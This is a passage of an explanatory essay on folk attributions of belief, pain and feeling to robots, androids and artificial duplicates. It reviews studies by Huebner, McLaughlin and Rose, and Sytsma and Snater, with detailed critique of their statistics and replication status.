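Knobe may have been working from different figures. When Mind Hacks discussed his article in July 2008, it linked to a draft of Huebner's paper, and the final version did not appear until 2010. Knobe ended by saying that nobody had yet proposed a single theory to explain why people grant some beings thoughts but not feelings.

### Feeling and moral concern

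Huebner's paper offers part of such a theory. He argues that people ascribe belief to anything organised in the right way, a claim that goes well beyond these two experiments. In his view, people ascribe pain and emotion to distinguish "subjects of moral concern" from "mere things". He also thinks philosophers who argue about phenomenal consciousness in general overlook this connection between feeling and moral concern.

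Huebner borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking the intentional stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, as a chess player might do with a chess computer. Taking the personal stance means also treating it as a person, to whom moral attitudes apply. Huebner thinks the participants who granted David a belief but not feelings took only the intentional stance towards him. A reviewer objected to his using "personhood" for what people recognise when they take the personal stance, since other animals have some of the same states. Huebner kept the word because moral philosophers use it, but conceded that it was "less than ideal".

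He illustrates the idea with the film *Blade Runner*, in which a detective called Deckard hunts down and "retires" (kills) replicants, artificial beings that are hard to distinguish from humans. The 2007 cut contains evidence that Deckard is a replicant himself. Huebner thinks viewers who already feel compassion for Deckard will find it morally unacceptable that he too could be retired. If so, learning that someone is artificial need not end existing moral concern, though Huebner's participants had no history of compassion for David.

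Some of the evidence for the link comes from Gray, Gray and Wegner, who had more than 1,200 people compare characters including a baby, a frog, a robot and God. The answers fell along two dimensions, which they called experience (hunger, fear, pain) and agency (planning, memory, thought). They also asked which of two characters it would be more painful to harm. The answers correlated strongly with a character's score for experience (r = .85) and only weakly with its agency score (r = .26).

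The difference is striking, but a correlation cannot show the direction of causation. People may be reluctant to harm babies because they think babies feel a great deal, or they may believe this because they already care about babies. The question also measures how unpleasant someone would find it to do harm, which is not quite the same as how wrong they think the harm would be.

Another result once seemed to support Huebner's emphasis on pleasant and unpleasant states. Sytsma and Machery found that people were less willing to say that a robot could smell vomit or bananas than a smell with no pleasant or unpleasant associations. They proposed that ordinary people distinguish states that feel good or bad from all others, which would put pain and happiness in one group and seeing red in the other. Sytsma gave up the proposal in 2012, after further experiments.

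Arico raised a different objection to Huebner's theory. Huebner holds that people use one concept when they ascribe belief and others when they ascribe pain or emotion, but Arico did not see how this explains the way people decide whether a given being can feel. They would still need a reason to apply one concept and not another. Moral concern alone cannot be that reason, because in Huebner's theory people rely on a being's feelings to decide whether it deserves concern. People must first respond to some other cue, such as a face, a cry or living tissue, and Huebner's two experiments test only crude versions of these cues.

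### Switching off an android

Huebner asked participants what David believed and felt, but not how anyone ought to treat him. He did ask a moral question in an unpublished study with Jesse Prinz, in which participants read about a scientist who turns off an android and erases his program without asking permission. The android looks and behaves like an ordinary human. In one version he can feel pain when he is damaged, and in the other he has hopes, fears and other emotions. Participants rated the scientist's act from 1 ("completely permissible") to 7 ("morally forbidden").

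The mean rating was 3.10 for the android with pain and 3.21 for the android with emotions, and the difference was not significant (t(87) = .30, p = .77). Huebner was surprised by this and suggested that it might further confirm that what matters morally about both states is their affective side, meaning how good or bad they feel.

Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. The published means and standard deviations imply a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of roughly −0.7 to 0.9 points. A very large difference is therefore unlikely, but either emotions or pain could matter more than the other by over half a point on the seven-point scale.

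Even if the two means were equal, that would not show that either capacity made people care about the android. Both means are below 4, the middle of the scale, so on average participants leaned towards thinking that the scientist had done nothing seriously wrong. They might have given the same rating to an android that felt nothing. To find out, Huebner and Prinz would have needed a third version of the story, with an android that thinks and plans but has no feelings.

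The low ratings don't refute Huebner's theory either. Some participants may not have believed that an android could feel, despite what they read, much as many had doubted that David could. Others may have accepted that the android could feel pain but thought that being switched off would not hurt. Whether it is wrong to end a being's existence painlessly is a separate question from whether it is wrong to make it suffer, so a story in which the scientist damages the android's arm would have tested the moral importance of pain more directly.

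## Is the split between belief and feeling statistically sound, and has it been replicated?

Huebner's conclusion depends on making David artificial lowering agreement that he feels something by more than it lowers agreement that he believes something. If both fell equally, people would just be more reluctant to credit machines with any mental state, and there would be no split to explain. Psychologists call this kind of split a dissociation and test for it by looking for an interaction, which here means that the version of David people read about affects their agreement differently for statements about belief than for statements about feeling.

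### Why two separate tests are not enough

Huebner found that the type of being had a significant effect on pain ratings but not on belief ratings. This doesn't show that the two effects differ. In the made-up example below, separate groups of people rate a human and a robot for pain and for belief. The standard error measures how uncertain each drop in rating from human to robot is.

| | Human | Robot | Fall | Standard error | p |
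|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.25 | .02 |
| Belief | 4.2 | 3.8 | 0.4 | 0.25 | .11 |
| Difference between the falls | | | 0.2 | 0.35 | .57 |

Only the fall in pain is significant, but it differs from the fall in belief by just 0.2. Each fall has an error of 0.25, so the difference between them has an error of √(0.25² + 0.25²) = 0.35. Even if pain and belief fell equally, a difference at least this large would appear more than half the time.

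The mistake is common. In *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011), Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers reviewed 513 articles from five leading journals. Of these, 78 correctly tested the difference between two effects, while 79 inferred a difference because one effect was significant and the other was not. They thought most of the errors had no severe implications, but some contributed substantially to an article's main conclusions.

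### The interaction in Huebner's data

Huebner ran the right test and printed the results in his notes. Each participant rated both statements, so the test amounts to subtracting each person's feeling rating from their belief rating and checking whether the average gap differs between the four beings. The gap did not differ significantly for pain (F(3,91) = 1.93, p = .130) or for happiness (F(3,105) = 1.76, p = .159). The type of being accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in the gaps for pain and 5 per cent for happiness. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values from separate studies, gives a combined p-value of about .10.

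Other results from the same analyses are significant but don't establish a split. Averaged over all four beings, participants rated belief higher than pain (F(1,91) = 11.03, p = .001) and higher than happiness (F(1,105) = 19.82, p < .001). These differences could appear even if the gap between belief and feeling were the same for the ordinary man as for the robots.

A non-significant interaction doesn't show that belief and feeling fell equally. Huebner's complaint about dismissing non-significant differences applies to his interaction tests, but it also applies to his belief ratings, so he can't treat a non-significant fall in belief as no fall. Knobe told readers of Scientific American that Huebner had found the "same asymmetry" for robots as for corporations, but neither interaction test confirms that pattern.

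### The case for a narrower test

A good defense of Huebner is that the interaction test can dilute a real effect. With four beings, the test combines three independent comparisons, and F is in effect their average. If the beings differ mainly in one respect, such as how many artificial parts they have, the other comparisons add mostly noise. A single contrast, a weighted comparison of the group averages chosen to fit one hypothesis, avoids this problem.

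A contrast can't account for more variation than the three comparisons do together, so its F can be at most three times the overall F. The maximum is 3 × 1.93 = 5.79 for pain and 3 × 1.76 = 5.28 for happiness. A contrast that reached either maximum would be significant, with p about .02, because the 5 per cent threshold for a single contrast is about 3.9.

The contrast between the ordinary man and the robot with a processor is an obvious one for pain, and it probably comes close to the maximum. Pain ratings fell by about 1.5 standard deviations between these two beings and belief ratings by about 0.7, so pain ratings fell by about 0.8 more. Calculating F also requires the correlation between people's belief and pain ratings. Huebner didn't publish it, but his tests imply that it was about .35 if the two sets of ratings were equally spread out. The contrast would then have an F of about 5.

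The counts of people who agreed provide another check. Between the same two beings, agreement about belief fell by 9 percentage points and agreement about pain by about 60. The uncertainty in the difference between these falls depends on how many people agreed with both statements, which Huebner did not report. The totals limit what that overlap can be, and even the least favourable overlap gives a significant difference (p of about .035). For happiness, the possible overlaps give p-values from below .001 to about .18, so the totals don't show whether the difference is significant.

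However, these calculations use contrasts chosen after the results were known. Huebner's notes describe the separate tests of belief and feeling as planned comparisons, but contain no contrast for the interaction. Someone who looks at the averages and then tests the largest difference will get a significant result far more than 5 per cent of the time, even when there are no real differences. Scheffé's method corrects for this by allowing for every contrast a researcher might have picked. It raises the threshold here to about 8.1, and both 5.79 and 5.28 fall below that.

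Scheffé's method is arguably too strict, since it corrects for every possible contrast, and nobody would have considered most of them. But Huebner had several sensible contrasts to choose from, such as the ordinary man against the other three beings together, human bodies against robot bodies, or brains against processors. His results suggest a split, especially for pain, but confirming it would take new data and a contrast chosen in advance.

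### How many people a good test needs

An interaction is harder to detect than the fall in pain because it is smaller and noisier. With a correlation of .35, the gap between a person's two ratings has a standard deviation √(2 − 2 × 0.35) = 1.14 times that of a single rating. An extra fall of 0.8 standard deviations of a single rating is then about 0.7 standard deviations of the gap, less than half the 1.5 for pain alone. Because the sample needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, detecting the extra fall requires more than four times as many people. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of medical trial methods, includes similar advice that researchers interested in interactions should increase their samples considerably.

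Power is the probability that a study will get a significant result if the effect is real. The estimates in the next table assume that belief and pain ratings are equally spread, that their correlation is .35, and that the extra fall for the two mixed beings is half that for the robot with a processor. The top row uses the extra fall estimated from Huebner's data, and the bottom row uses half of it because an effect that stands out in a small sample is often smaller in the population.

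| True extra fall in pain | Power of the overall test, 25 per group | Power of one planned contrast, 25 per group | People per group for 90% power with the contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 standard deviations | 51% | 69% | 44 |
| 0.4 standard deviations | 15% | 23% | about 170 |

Huebner's overall test therefore had about an even chance of detecting a split as large as the one in his own data, and little chance of detecting a split half that size. A good replication would need about 170 people per group, or nearly 700 in all. The correlation in the happiness experiment seems to have been lower, at about .1 (again assuming equal spread), and with that correlation a replication would need about 240 people per group.

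Replicators often choose a sample size that would give high power if the original estimate were exactly right. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) warns that this generally produces less power than intended, even without selective publication or manipulated results, and recommends the largest feasible sample. For Huebner's pain experiment, 95 per cent power on the original estimate would require about 54 people per group. If the true extra fall were half as large as estimated, a replication of that size would have only about a 44 per cent chance of success.

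A replication the size of Huebner's experiments might be inconclusive. *A Bayes Factor for Replications of ANOVA Results* (2016) discusses a study in which Albarracín and colleagues found a significant interaction among 98 students (p = .02). Sonnleitner and Voracek repeated the study with 105 people and found no significant interaction (p = .085). A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, showed that the second study was not evidence for or against a successful replication.

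### One belief and one feeling

Each experiment used only one belief and one feeling, so the statistical tests generalise to other people but not to other sentences. Adding participants would not fix this. The beliefs were also about elementary mathematics, which people expect computers to be good at. Someone might accept that a processor believes that 2+2=4 but doubt that it believes its neighbour is dishonest. If agreement with everyday beliefs fell as far as agreement about pain, the split would be between mathematics and other mental states.

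Small changes in wording can also matter. When Fiala, Arico and Nichols asked people to tick statements about the simple robot Jimmy, 7 of 25 (28 per cent) ticked "Jimmy saw green". In Sytsma's slightly altered rerun, 42 per cent ticked "Jimmy saw blue". When he changed the statement to "Jimmy saw the blue box", slightly more than half ticked it. The samples were different, but the total rise of more than 20 points is nearly as large as the effect of a processor on agreement about pain or happiness.

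Agreement about the ordinary man's beliefs was modest (73 and 81 per cent). If the other participants would not have agreed with the statement about anybody, their answers could fall only a little when David became artificial, and the measured fall in belief would be too small. Dividing each fall by the share of participants who agreed about the ordinary man allows for this. Between him and the robot with a processor, agreement about belief then falls by 12 per cent and agreement about pain by about 73 per cent. In the second experiment, agreement about belief falls by 8 per cent and agreement about happiness by 48 per cent. The low starting point for belief therefore doesn't explain why feeling fell so much further.

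Some interactions exist only on a particular rating scale, according to teaching slides from psyTeachR, a site for psychology students. The step from "neutral" to "agree" may not represent the same change of opinion as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". This is less of a problem for Huebner than for many studies because ratings of belief and feeling started at similar levels for the ordinary man. If two ratings start at the same level and one falls further, stretching parts of the scale changes the sizes of the falls but not which is larger. This assumes that people use the scale in the same way for both statements.

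A better questionnaire would include several feelings and several beliefs, including some about people or everyday events. It would also include a question to check that participants had understood what was inside David's head.

### Has anyone repeated the experiments?

A direct replication follows the original method as closely as possible, while a conceptual replication deliberately changes part of it. Neither Huebner nor any of his critics appears to have published or posted a direct replication of the four-being design, though an obscure or unpublished one may exist. Knobe and Christian Mott used to keep a web page of direct replications in experimental philosophy, including unpublished ones. It listed 99 by November 2017.

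Sytsma has rerun other researchers' studies of robots and discussed his results with Huebner, but his chapter does not replicate Huebner's experiment. It mentions Huebner's "sophisticated cyborgs and robots" only in a list of examples, and its new studies use Jimmy and a human student.

The closest thing to a replication is Huebner's own second experiment, which again found lower ratings of feeling for the robot with a processor but no significant interaction.

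Later researchers have studied similar questions with robot babies and with exact copies of a person. Their work can show whether people separate belief from feeling in other cases, but it doesn't replace repeating the original experiment. In *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy* (2018), Cova, Strickland and colleagues quote a warning against relying on conceptual replications alone, because when one fails, researchers can blame the change of method and keep the original claim.

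### The X-Phi Replicability Project

Cova and his colleagues reported on the X-Phi Replicability Project, in which 20 teams from eight countries repeated 40 studies in experimental philosophy ("x-phi"). The organisers started with 242 papers published between 2003 and 2015. For almost every year, they chose the most cited paper and two others at random, and they replaced some studies that were hard to repeat.

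Huebner's paper is neither on the project's list nor among the 39 studies that FORRT, an open-science group, lists for the project in its online atlas of replications. Both lists include Sytsma and Machery's study of Jimmy, which replaced a study of Cantonese speakers that no team had the resources to repeat. The study of Jimmy replicated successfully, but Jimmy has only one body and one controller, so this result can't confirm what Huebner found by varying body and controller separately.

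The teams judged that 31 of the 40 studies had replicated. Of the 37 studies that originally reported a significant result, 29 produced one again in the same direction. A stricter test compared the sizes of the original and new effects, and 24 of 34 studies passed, or about 71 per cent.

These rates are encouraging for the field, but they don't show that a study nobody repeated would replicate. The success rate was 90 per cent for studies that changed the content of what participants read, as Huebner's did, but 25 per cent both for studies that changed only how the material was presented and for studies that compared groups of people. The 90 per cent figure is more relevant to Huebner's study, though only two of the 40 studies were in the philosophy of mind.

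Even if the project had included Huebner's paper, it might not have tested the split. Each team chose one main result, normally from a paper's first study. For Huebner, that could easily have been the effect of the type of being on pain ratings, which was large and highly significant. A successful replication would show that people attribute pain less readily to artificial beings, but not that the drop is smaller for belief.

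A finding can also replicate but with a much smaller effect than first reported. Cova and colleagues cite an experiment by Nichols and Knobe on moral responsibility in a world where earlier events determine everything people do. When the story described an emotionally charged action, the share of participants who held the agent responsible rose from 23 to 64 per cent. A later analysis of several replications confirmed the effect but found that emotion accounted for only 1 per cent of the variation in people's answers. If the fall in pain ratings shrank in the same way, it might be no larger than the fall in belief, though a large enough study would still find it statistically significant.

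## Robot babies and koalas that behave like living ones

Huebner asked each participant about one belief and one feeling in a single being. For a 2018 chapter, McLaughlin and Rose had each participant rate four sensations in eight beings: a newborn baby, a koala, a praying mantis, a Venus flytrap and a robot copy of each. The copies looked and behaved like the originals but were made of silicon and steel. Anyone who rated a robot differently from its living counterpart must therefore have relied on something other than appearance or behavior.

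### A law linking behaviour and feeling

The studies targeted a thesis that McLaughlin and Rose call nomological behaviourism ("nomological" means concerning laws of nature). It holds that, by natural law, two beings with exactly the same behavioural dispositions have the same experiences. A behavioural disposition is a tendency to do something outwardly in certain circumstances, such as crying when pinched. Two beings share all their dispositions only if they would act alike in every situation, including those that never arise. McLaughlin and Rose attribute the thesis to Daniel Dennett, who wrote that "necessarily, if two organisms are exactly behaviorally alike, they are psychologically exactly alike". They take his "necessarily" to refer to natural law.

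On an older view, analytical behaviourism, the link between behaviour and feeling is part of the meaning of words like "pain". A nomological behaviourist can admit that we can imagine a robot that acts hurt but feels nothing, and claim only that such a robot is impossible under the laws of nature, as signals faster than light are. The same distinction comes up in debates about the Turing test, which judges a machine's intelligence by its verbal behaviour. Block described an unintelligent machine that would pass. The AI researcher Stuart Shieber accepts that such a machine is logically possible but thinks the laws of nature rule it out.

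McLaughlin and Rose think it would be very hard to copy all the dispositions of an adult human, because adults talk. Newborns don't talk and koalas do very little, so robots with their dispositions seem much closer to being built. If nomological behaviourism were true, those robots would feel pain and have moral rights. McLaughlin and Rose think they would feel nothing, and that nobody who destroyed a robot baby should be charged with murder.

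The thesis is false if the laws of nature allow even one pair of beings that behave alike but differ in what they feel. McLaughlin and Rose believe that a newborn and its robot copy would be such a pair. A behaviourist can reply that the robot would feel whatever the newborn feels. McLaughlin and Rose ran their studies to find out whether ordinary people would agree.

### Jane and Jane-R

Participants read that Kymoto, a Japanese company, had built robot babies so that teenagers could practise looking after a newborn. The robots have silicon chips instead of neurons. They suck when a nipple touches their mouths, cry when somebody pinches them and crinkle their noses when a fly lands there. They turn milk into something that looks and smells like the contents of a nappy. A person could look after one for a full day without being able to tell that it was a robot. Kymoto had already built robot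 flytraps, mantises and koalas to the same standard.

The story then introduced particular pairs, such as Jane, a normal two-week-old baby, and Jane-R, a robot that looks like her identical twin. After each of four events, participants rated a statement about Jane-R and then the same statement about Jane, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree").

| Event | Statement about each twin |
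|---|---|
| A bee stings Jane-R and Jane | She feels a sensation of pain |
| A fly lands on each one's nose | She feels a sensation of an itch |
| Both are in the sun on a warm day | She feels a sensation of warmth |
| A person presses on each one's arm | She feels a sensation of pressure |

Each person also answered similar questions about the other three pairs, giving 32 ratings in all. The results therefore depend less on the wording of any one sentence than Huebner's do.

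The wording also suits people without philosophical training. Reuter thinks "feeling" may be the most promising everyday word for conscious states, although touch is the only sense it applies to naturally. In a database of conversations with children and adolescents, he found "hurt" 4,348 times and "itch" 43 times, but "conscious" or a similar term only once. The phrase "feels a sensation of pain" makes it harder for participants to treat pain as just something in a limb.

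### What an effect size of .757 means

McLaughlin and Rose recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 81 who answered every comprehension question correctly. One of these questions checked that participants had understood that Jane and Jane-R were indistinguishable in appearance and behaviour. Another question asked whether the twins were very different in material and internal structure, and 97.5 per cent said yes. (The chapter gives this as 72 of 81, which would be 89 per cent. The right number is probably 79.)

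Living things scored higher than robots (F(1,80) = 249.36, p < .001). McLaughlin and Rose show the averages in graphs without printing them in the text, but they do give an effect size called partial eta squared, which was .757. A statistical primer, *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives a formula that reproduces it from F and the two numbers in brackets:

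partial eta squared = (249.36 × 1) / (249.36 × 1 + 80) = .757

The value of .76 for the difference between living things and robots measures the average gap between their ratings only against how much that gap varied from person to person. It leaves out most of the variation in the ratings, such as the difference between people who give high ratings to everything and people who give low ones, so it does not mean that the difference between living things and robots explained 76 per cent of the variation. The type of creature and the type of sensation also had significant effects, with values of .427 and .253. The three values add up to 1.44, so they cannot be shares of a single total.

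Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, illustrate the problem with invented data in which an effect explains about 8 per cent of the total variation but has a partial eta squared of .48. The .757 therefore cannot be compared with the 22 per cent for pain in Huebner's first experiment, where different people rated each being. Brysbaert and Debeer also warn against applying the usual benchmarks, which count .14 as large, when the same people rate everything.

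The test shows that participants were very consistent. Dividing F by the number of participants and taking the square root gives √(249.36/81) = 1.75, so the average gap was 1.75 times the standard deviation of individual gaps. If the gaps followed a bell curve, about 96 per cent of people rated the living things higher overall. We can't work out how much higher from F, because an average gap of 3 points with a standard deviation of 1.7 would give about the same F as a gap of 0.7 points with a standard deviation of 0.4.

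### A plant with more feeling than a robot baby

McLaughlin and Rose noticed in their graphs that more people attributed the sensations to the Venus flytrap than to the robot koala or even the robot baby. They reported no statistical test of this difference. Behaviour can't explain it, since the robot baby acts exactly like a baby and the flytrap acts nothing like one. McLaughlin and Rose suggested that people consider flytraps more similar to humans and animals in material and structure than robots are, but said that this needed testing.

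Participants may instead have cared about whether a thing was alive. The story contrasted the robots with living things, and everything alive in the studies was also carbon-based. People may also have taken "feels a sensation of pressure" to mean that the flytrap detects an insect, but Jane-R reacts to touch too, so this reading should have raised her ratings as well. Whatever the reason, the finding is hard to reconcile with Knobe's emphasis on how human a body looks, since Jane-R looks completely human.

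McLaughlin and Rose connect their results with an argument by John Stuart Mill. Mill reasoned that since other people have bodies like his and behave as he does when he feels something, they have feelings too. The studies suggest that ordinary people also rely on both kinds of similarity. In the comparison between the flytrap and the robot baby, similarity of material, or simply being alive, seems to have counted for more than behaviour.

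This creates a difficulty for McLaughlin and Rose, who see no reason to think that a flytrap feels anything. They reject some participants' views about plants but want people's doubts about robots to count in assessing theories of consciousness. They accept that popular opinion may be wrong in both cases, but argue that a credible theory must fit our considered judgements as well as the physical facts, so behaviourists have to show that people are mistaken. They bet that the judgement about material will survive. A behaviourist could answer that people who think a plant feels because it is alive may deny that a robot feels merely because it isn't alive. A survey can show that nomological behaviourism conflicts with common opinion, but not whether it is true.

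### Do reflective people answer differently?

People might deny feeling to robots on first impulse but change their minds if they thought about it. To test this, McLaughlin and Rose repeated the study with 200 people, of whom they kept 170, and added the Cognitive Reflection Test at the end, a set of short problems with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants had to get every problem right to pass.

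People who passed the test tended to credit the robots with less feeling than those who failed, although McLaughlin and Rose had thought that reflective people might treat the twins more alike. The statistical evidence for this is thin. The only significant difference between the two groups was an interaction that also involved the type of creature (F(3,504) = 5.13), meaning that the association between passing and the gap between robots and living things varied by creature. McLaughlin and Rose found no significant difference in the overall gap, so their conclusion that material mattered more to people who passed is stronger than the evidence supports.

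The published statistics are also inconsistent. An F of 5.13 implies a partial eta squared of .030, but the chapter gives .017. A value of .017 implies an F of about 2.9, which also fits the printed "p < .05" better, since an F of 5.13 would have a p-value of about .002. Both values of partial eta squared indicate a small effect.

The second study still doesn't support the idea that reflection makes people more generous to robots. But passing a test of this kind shows that someone tends to check their first answer, not that they thought carefully about Jane-R. Although nobody was under time pressure, McLaughlin and Rose say they can't be confident that participants were reasoning slowly.

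### Why the result does not test functionalism

Participants had read that the robots were "very different in material composition and internal structure" from living things, and a different internal structure may not play the same functional role. When a fly lands on Jane-R, a simple trigger might make her nose crinkle, without any inner state that resembles discomfort or a wish for the fly to go away. A functionalist could therefore strongly agree that Jane feels an itch and strongly disagree that Jane-R does.

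Block argued more generally in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could behave alike, and be disposed to behave alike, but process information so differently that one is intelligent and the other isn't intelligent at all.

McLaughlin and Rose acknowledge that their studies don't settle whether people think what a being is made of matters only because it affects functional organisation. They think this would be difficult to ask, because a questionnaire would have to explain to people with no background in philosophy or psychology that two beings have the same pattern of inner causes and effects. In their experience, even students of philosophy of mind find this hard to grasp. McLaughlin and Rose simply assume that analytic functionalism is false for feelings. According to YHouse's (2018) notes on a lunchtime talk, McLaughlin distinguished "superficial" from "scientific"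 functional duplicates and said that superficial functionalism was not enough for consciousness.

The story is also a loose test of nomological behaviourism. The thesis is about beings with exactly the same dispositions, but Jane-R only matches Jane for a few days and doesn't grow. Jane will learn to crawl and talk, and participants had no reason to think that Jane-R would. So someone could accept the thesis and still deny that Jane-R feels the sting.

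In the first study, 22 per cent of participants did not think the story was possible, as did 26 per cent in the second. The degrees of freedom in the F tests show that McLaughlin and Rose kept these participants in the analysis. If the participants meant that natural law rules out such robots, their answers don't conflict with nomological behaviourism, which concerns only what natural law allows.

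### Rating the twins side by side

Participants always rated the robot first and its living twin immediately afterwards, which invites them to compare the two. *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, a meta-analysis of decisions about risk, describes two opposite effects that comparison can have. Participants may guess what the researchers are looking for and exaggerate the difference, or their first answer may influence the next and make the two more alike. The meta-analysis predicted larger differences when the same people took part in both conditions, because guesses about a study's purpose tend to magnify differences.

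Participants in the robot studies could easily have guessed the purpose, but that may not have changed their answers. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* reports studies in which researchers revealed their hypotheses to participants. In all three, including one that used vignettes about moral judgements, people correctly identified the hypotheses but did not appear to change their answers.

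Even participants who don't want to please the researchers may use the scale to express a contrast. Someone who intends to give Jane a 6 might give Jane-R a 2, but would give her a 4 if Jane weren't mentioned. Asking about the robot first doesn't prevent this, because each event involves both twins. McLaughlin and Rose could have checked for it by varying the order or by asking different people about each twin. Huebner found lower pain ratings for artificial beings without any such comparison, so rating the twins side by side is unlikely to have created the whole gap, though it may well have widened it.

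Having the same people rate both twins does have one advantage for testing opinions about nomological behaviourism. Someone who agrees that Jane feels the sting but disagrees that Jane-R does has judged that two beings who behave alike differ in what they feel. If separate groups had rated the twins, a lower average for Jane-R would not have shown that any one person held both opinions.

### What else differed between the twins

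Jane-R differs from Jane in more than her material. She isn't alive, a company made her, and she exists to imitate a baby. Block's doubt about bodies designed to mimic humans therefore applies to her crying, and would apply equally to an imitation made of flesh.

Elsewhere in the chapter, McLaughlin and Rose describe an imaginary baby, Art, who could help to separate these factors. Scientists assemble a sperm and an egg from basic molecules, and the resulting baby is physically just like any other. McLaughlin and Rose have no doubt that Art could feel, despite being an artefact. They did not ask participants about Art. If people gave Art the same ratings as Jane, the fact that scientists made Jane-R would not explain her low scores. If they rated Art lower than Jane, Jane-R's silicon and steel could not be the whole explanation.

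The story also drew attention to the robots' materials by telling participants that steel and silicon do not naturally occur in living things, and that the robots had chips where a baby has neurons. What people hear can strongly affect their views about machine minds. In an experiment in *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), people who watched videos suggesting that robots could have a conscious mind rated this idea 6.36 on average, compared with 3.02 in the "no mind" condition. They were rating what robots could have, not whether a particular robot feels a sting, so a different story might have changed the ratings of Jane-R less. Still, those ratings may reflect what participants had just read as much as any settled opinion.

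None of the 32 ratings was about a belief, desire or other intentional state. McLaughlin and Rose suggest that knowing what a robot is made of might stop people from ascribing pain to it but not beliefs and preferences, and they cite Huebner's results as complementing theirs. But their participants may have doubted that the robots had any mental states. The researchers could have asked whether Jane-R wants milk or whether the robot koala knows where the leaves are, though beliefs about arithmetic would make little sense for a newborn or a koala. They asked only about sensations, so their studies support Huebner's finding that people ascribe less feeling to artificial beings, but not his less certain claim that ascriptions of feeling drop more than ascriptions of belief.

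## Exact copies of a person in an android or a computer

McLaughlin and Rose's participants read that a robot baby was built differently inside, so they could deny that it feels without rejecting functionalism. Other researchers have reduced this difference by using stories in which scientists copy a human brain. A perfect copy should have the same inner organisation as the original, whatever it is made of.

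Justin Sytsma and Melissa Snater argue in *Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will* (2021) that "conscious" in everyday speech mostly means awake, aware or in control, and does not refer to phenomenal states. Their participants imagined that scientists had scanned their own body and brain. In one version, the scientists build an android that looks exactly like the participant and install a perfect computer simulation of the participant's working brain in it. In the other, they rebuild the participant molecule by molecule, including the brain.

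The android corresponds to Huebner's robot-CPU case, and the physical duplicate is closest to his human-brain case, except that it was manufactured. The study included no android with a living brain and no human body with a computer in its head, so it can't separate the effect of the body from the effect of the controller. Both copies share the original's appearance and, supposedly, the workings of the original's brain, but the stories didn't describe their behaviour or memories, so participants had to judge for themselves what each could do.

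### Pain, thought and colour

Sytsma and Snater found participants by advertising a free personality test on Google. They analysed answers from 886 people in more than 100 countries, with an average age of 25. Of these, 482 read about the android and 404 about the physical duplicate. Everyone rated 25 statements about their copy from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 7 ("agree strongly"). The table gives the average ratings for twelve of the statements, taken from the *Supplemental Materials for “Consciousness, Phenomenal Consciousness, and Free Will”*.

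| The duplicate would... | Android | Physical duplicate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| feel pain when injured | 4.25 | 4.88 | −0.63 |
| deserve human rights | 4.46 | 5.07 | −0.61 |
| be alive | 4.47 | 4.96 | −0.49 |
| have dreams during sleep | 3.98 | 4.41 | −0.43 |
| have emotions | 4.40 | 4.79 | −0.39 |
| think | 5.05 | 5.21 | −0.16 |
| have moods | 4.56 | 4.71 | −0.15 |
| be conscious | 4.70 | 4.79 | −0.09 |
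| see colours | 5.61 | 5.66 | −0.05 |
| experience sights and sounds | 5.50 | 5.47 | +0.03 |
| understand English | 5.81 | 5.46 | +0.35 |
| have memories of past events | 4.78 | 4.39 | +0.39 |

After a correction for 25 tests, only the differences for pain, human rights and being alive were significant. Thinking did not differ significantly even before the correction (p = .24). As with Huebner's results, these separate tests don't establish a split between feeling and thinking, but the published figures allow a rough test. Dividing each difference by its t-value gives standard errors of 0.151 for pain and 0.136 for thinking. Ratings of pain fell by 0.47 more than ratings of thinking. If the two ratings were unrelated, the standard error of this difference would be √(0.151² + 0.136²) = 0.203, which gives a p-value of about .02. People who grant a copy one ability probably tend to grant it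 others, which would make the evidence stronger. With a correlation of .5, p would be about .001.

This is better evidence of a split between thinking and pain than either of Huebner's interaction tests, mostly because the sample is much larger. But the split is much smaller. Pain fell by 0.28 standard deviations and thinking by about 0.08, whereas between Huebner's ordinary man and his robot with a processor, pain fell by roughly 1.5 and belief by roughly 0.7.

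But the other ratings don't divide neatly into thoughts and feelings. Moods fell no further than thinking, and the android scored as high as the physical duplicate for experiencing sights and sounds. If people thought that phenomenal states in general required flesh, these ratings should have been lower. "Seeing colours" can mean merely detecting them, but that reading fits "experiencing" sights and sounds less well. Emotions fell more than thinking, but the difference isn't significant on the same rough test (p of about .11 with a correlation of .5).

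Scores fell most for the statements about pain, rights and being alive. Dreaming came next, though that difference was not significant after the correction. This suggests that people connect pain with being alive, which would also help explain why a Venus flytrap seemed to score above a robot baby. Answers from careful readers also support this. Sytsma and Snater included a demanding attention check, which only 41 per cent of those who took it passed. Among people who passed, the android scored 0.96 points lower than the physical duplicate for pain and 1.03 lower for being alive, but only 0.01 lower for seeing colours. Among people who failed, the gaps were 0.60 for pain and 0.22 for being alive.

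The android scored higher than the physical duplicate for understanding English and for memory. Neither difference is significant after the correction, but the contrast between English and pain is. The android scored 0.35 higher for English and 0.63 lower for pain, and the gap between these differences would remain significant even after a correction for all 300 possible pairs of statements. A general reluctance to credit machines with abilities can't explain why one rating rose and the other fell.

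The memory ratings also cast doubt on whether participants accepted the premise. Someone with an exact copy of your brain should remember what you remember, yet the physical duplicate's memory rating averaged only 4.39, barely on the side of agreement. Some people may have pictured the duplicate as a newborn adult and the android as a machine loaded with data. If so, they did not imagine the two copies as having the same inner organisation, as the story specified.

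### Doubts about a copy made of flesh

The physical duplicate's pain rating of 4.88 is low for a being physically just like the participant. Participants did not rate an ordinary human for comparison, but one would presumably have scored close to 7. If so, the flesh copy falls short by about 2 points and the android by less than 3, so most of the android's shortfall would have nothing to do with silicon.

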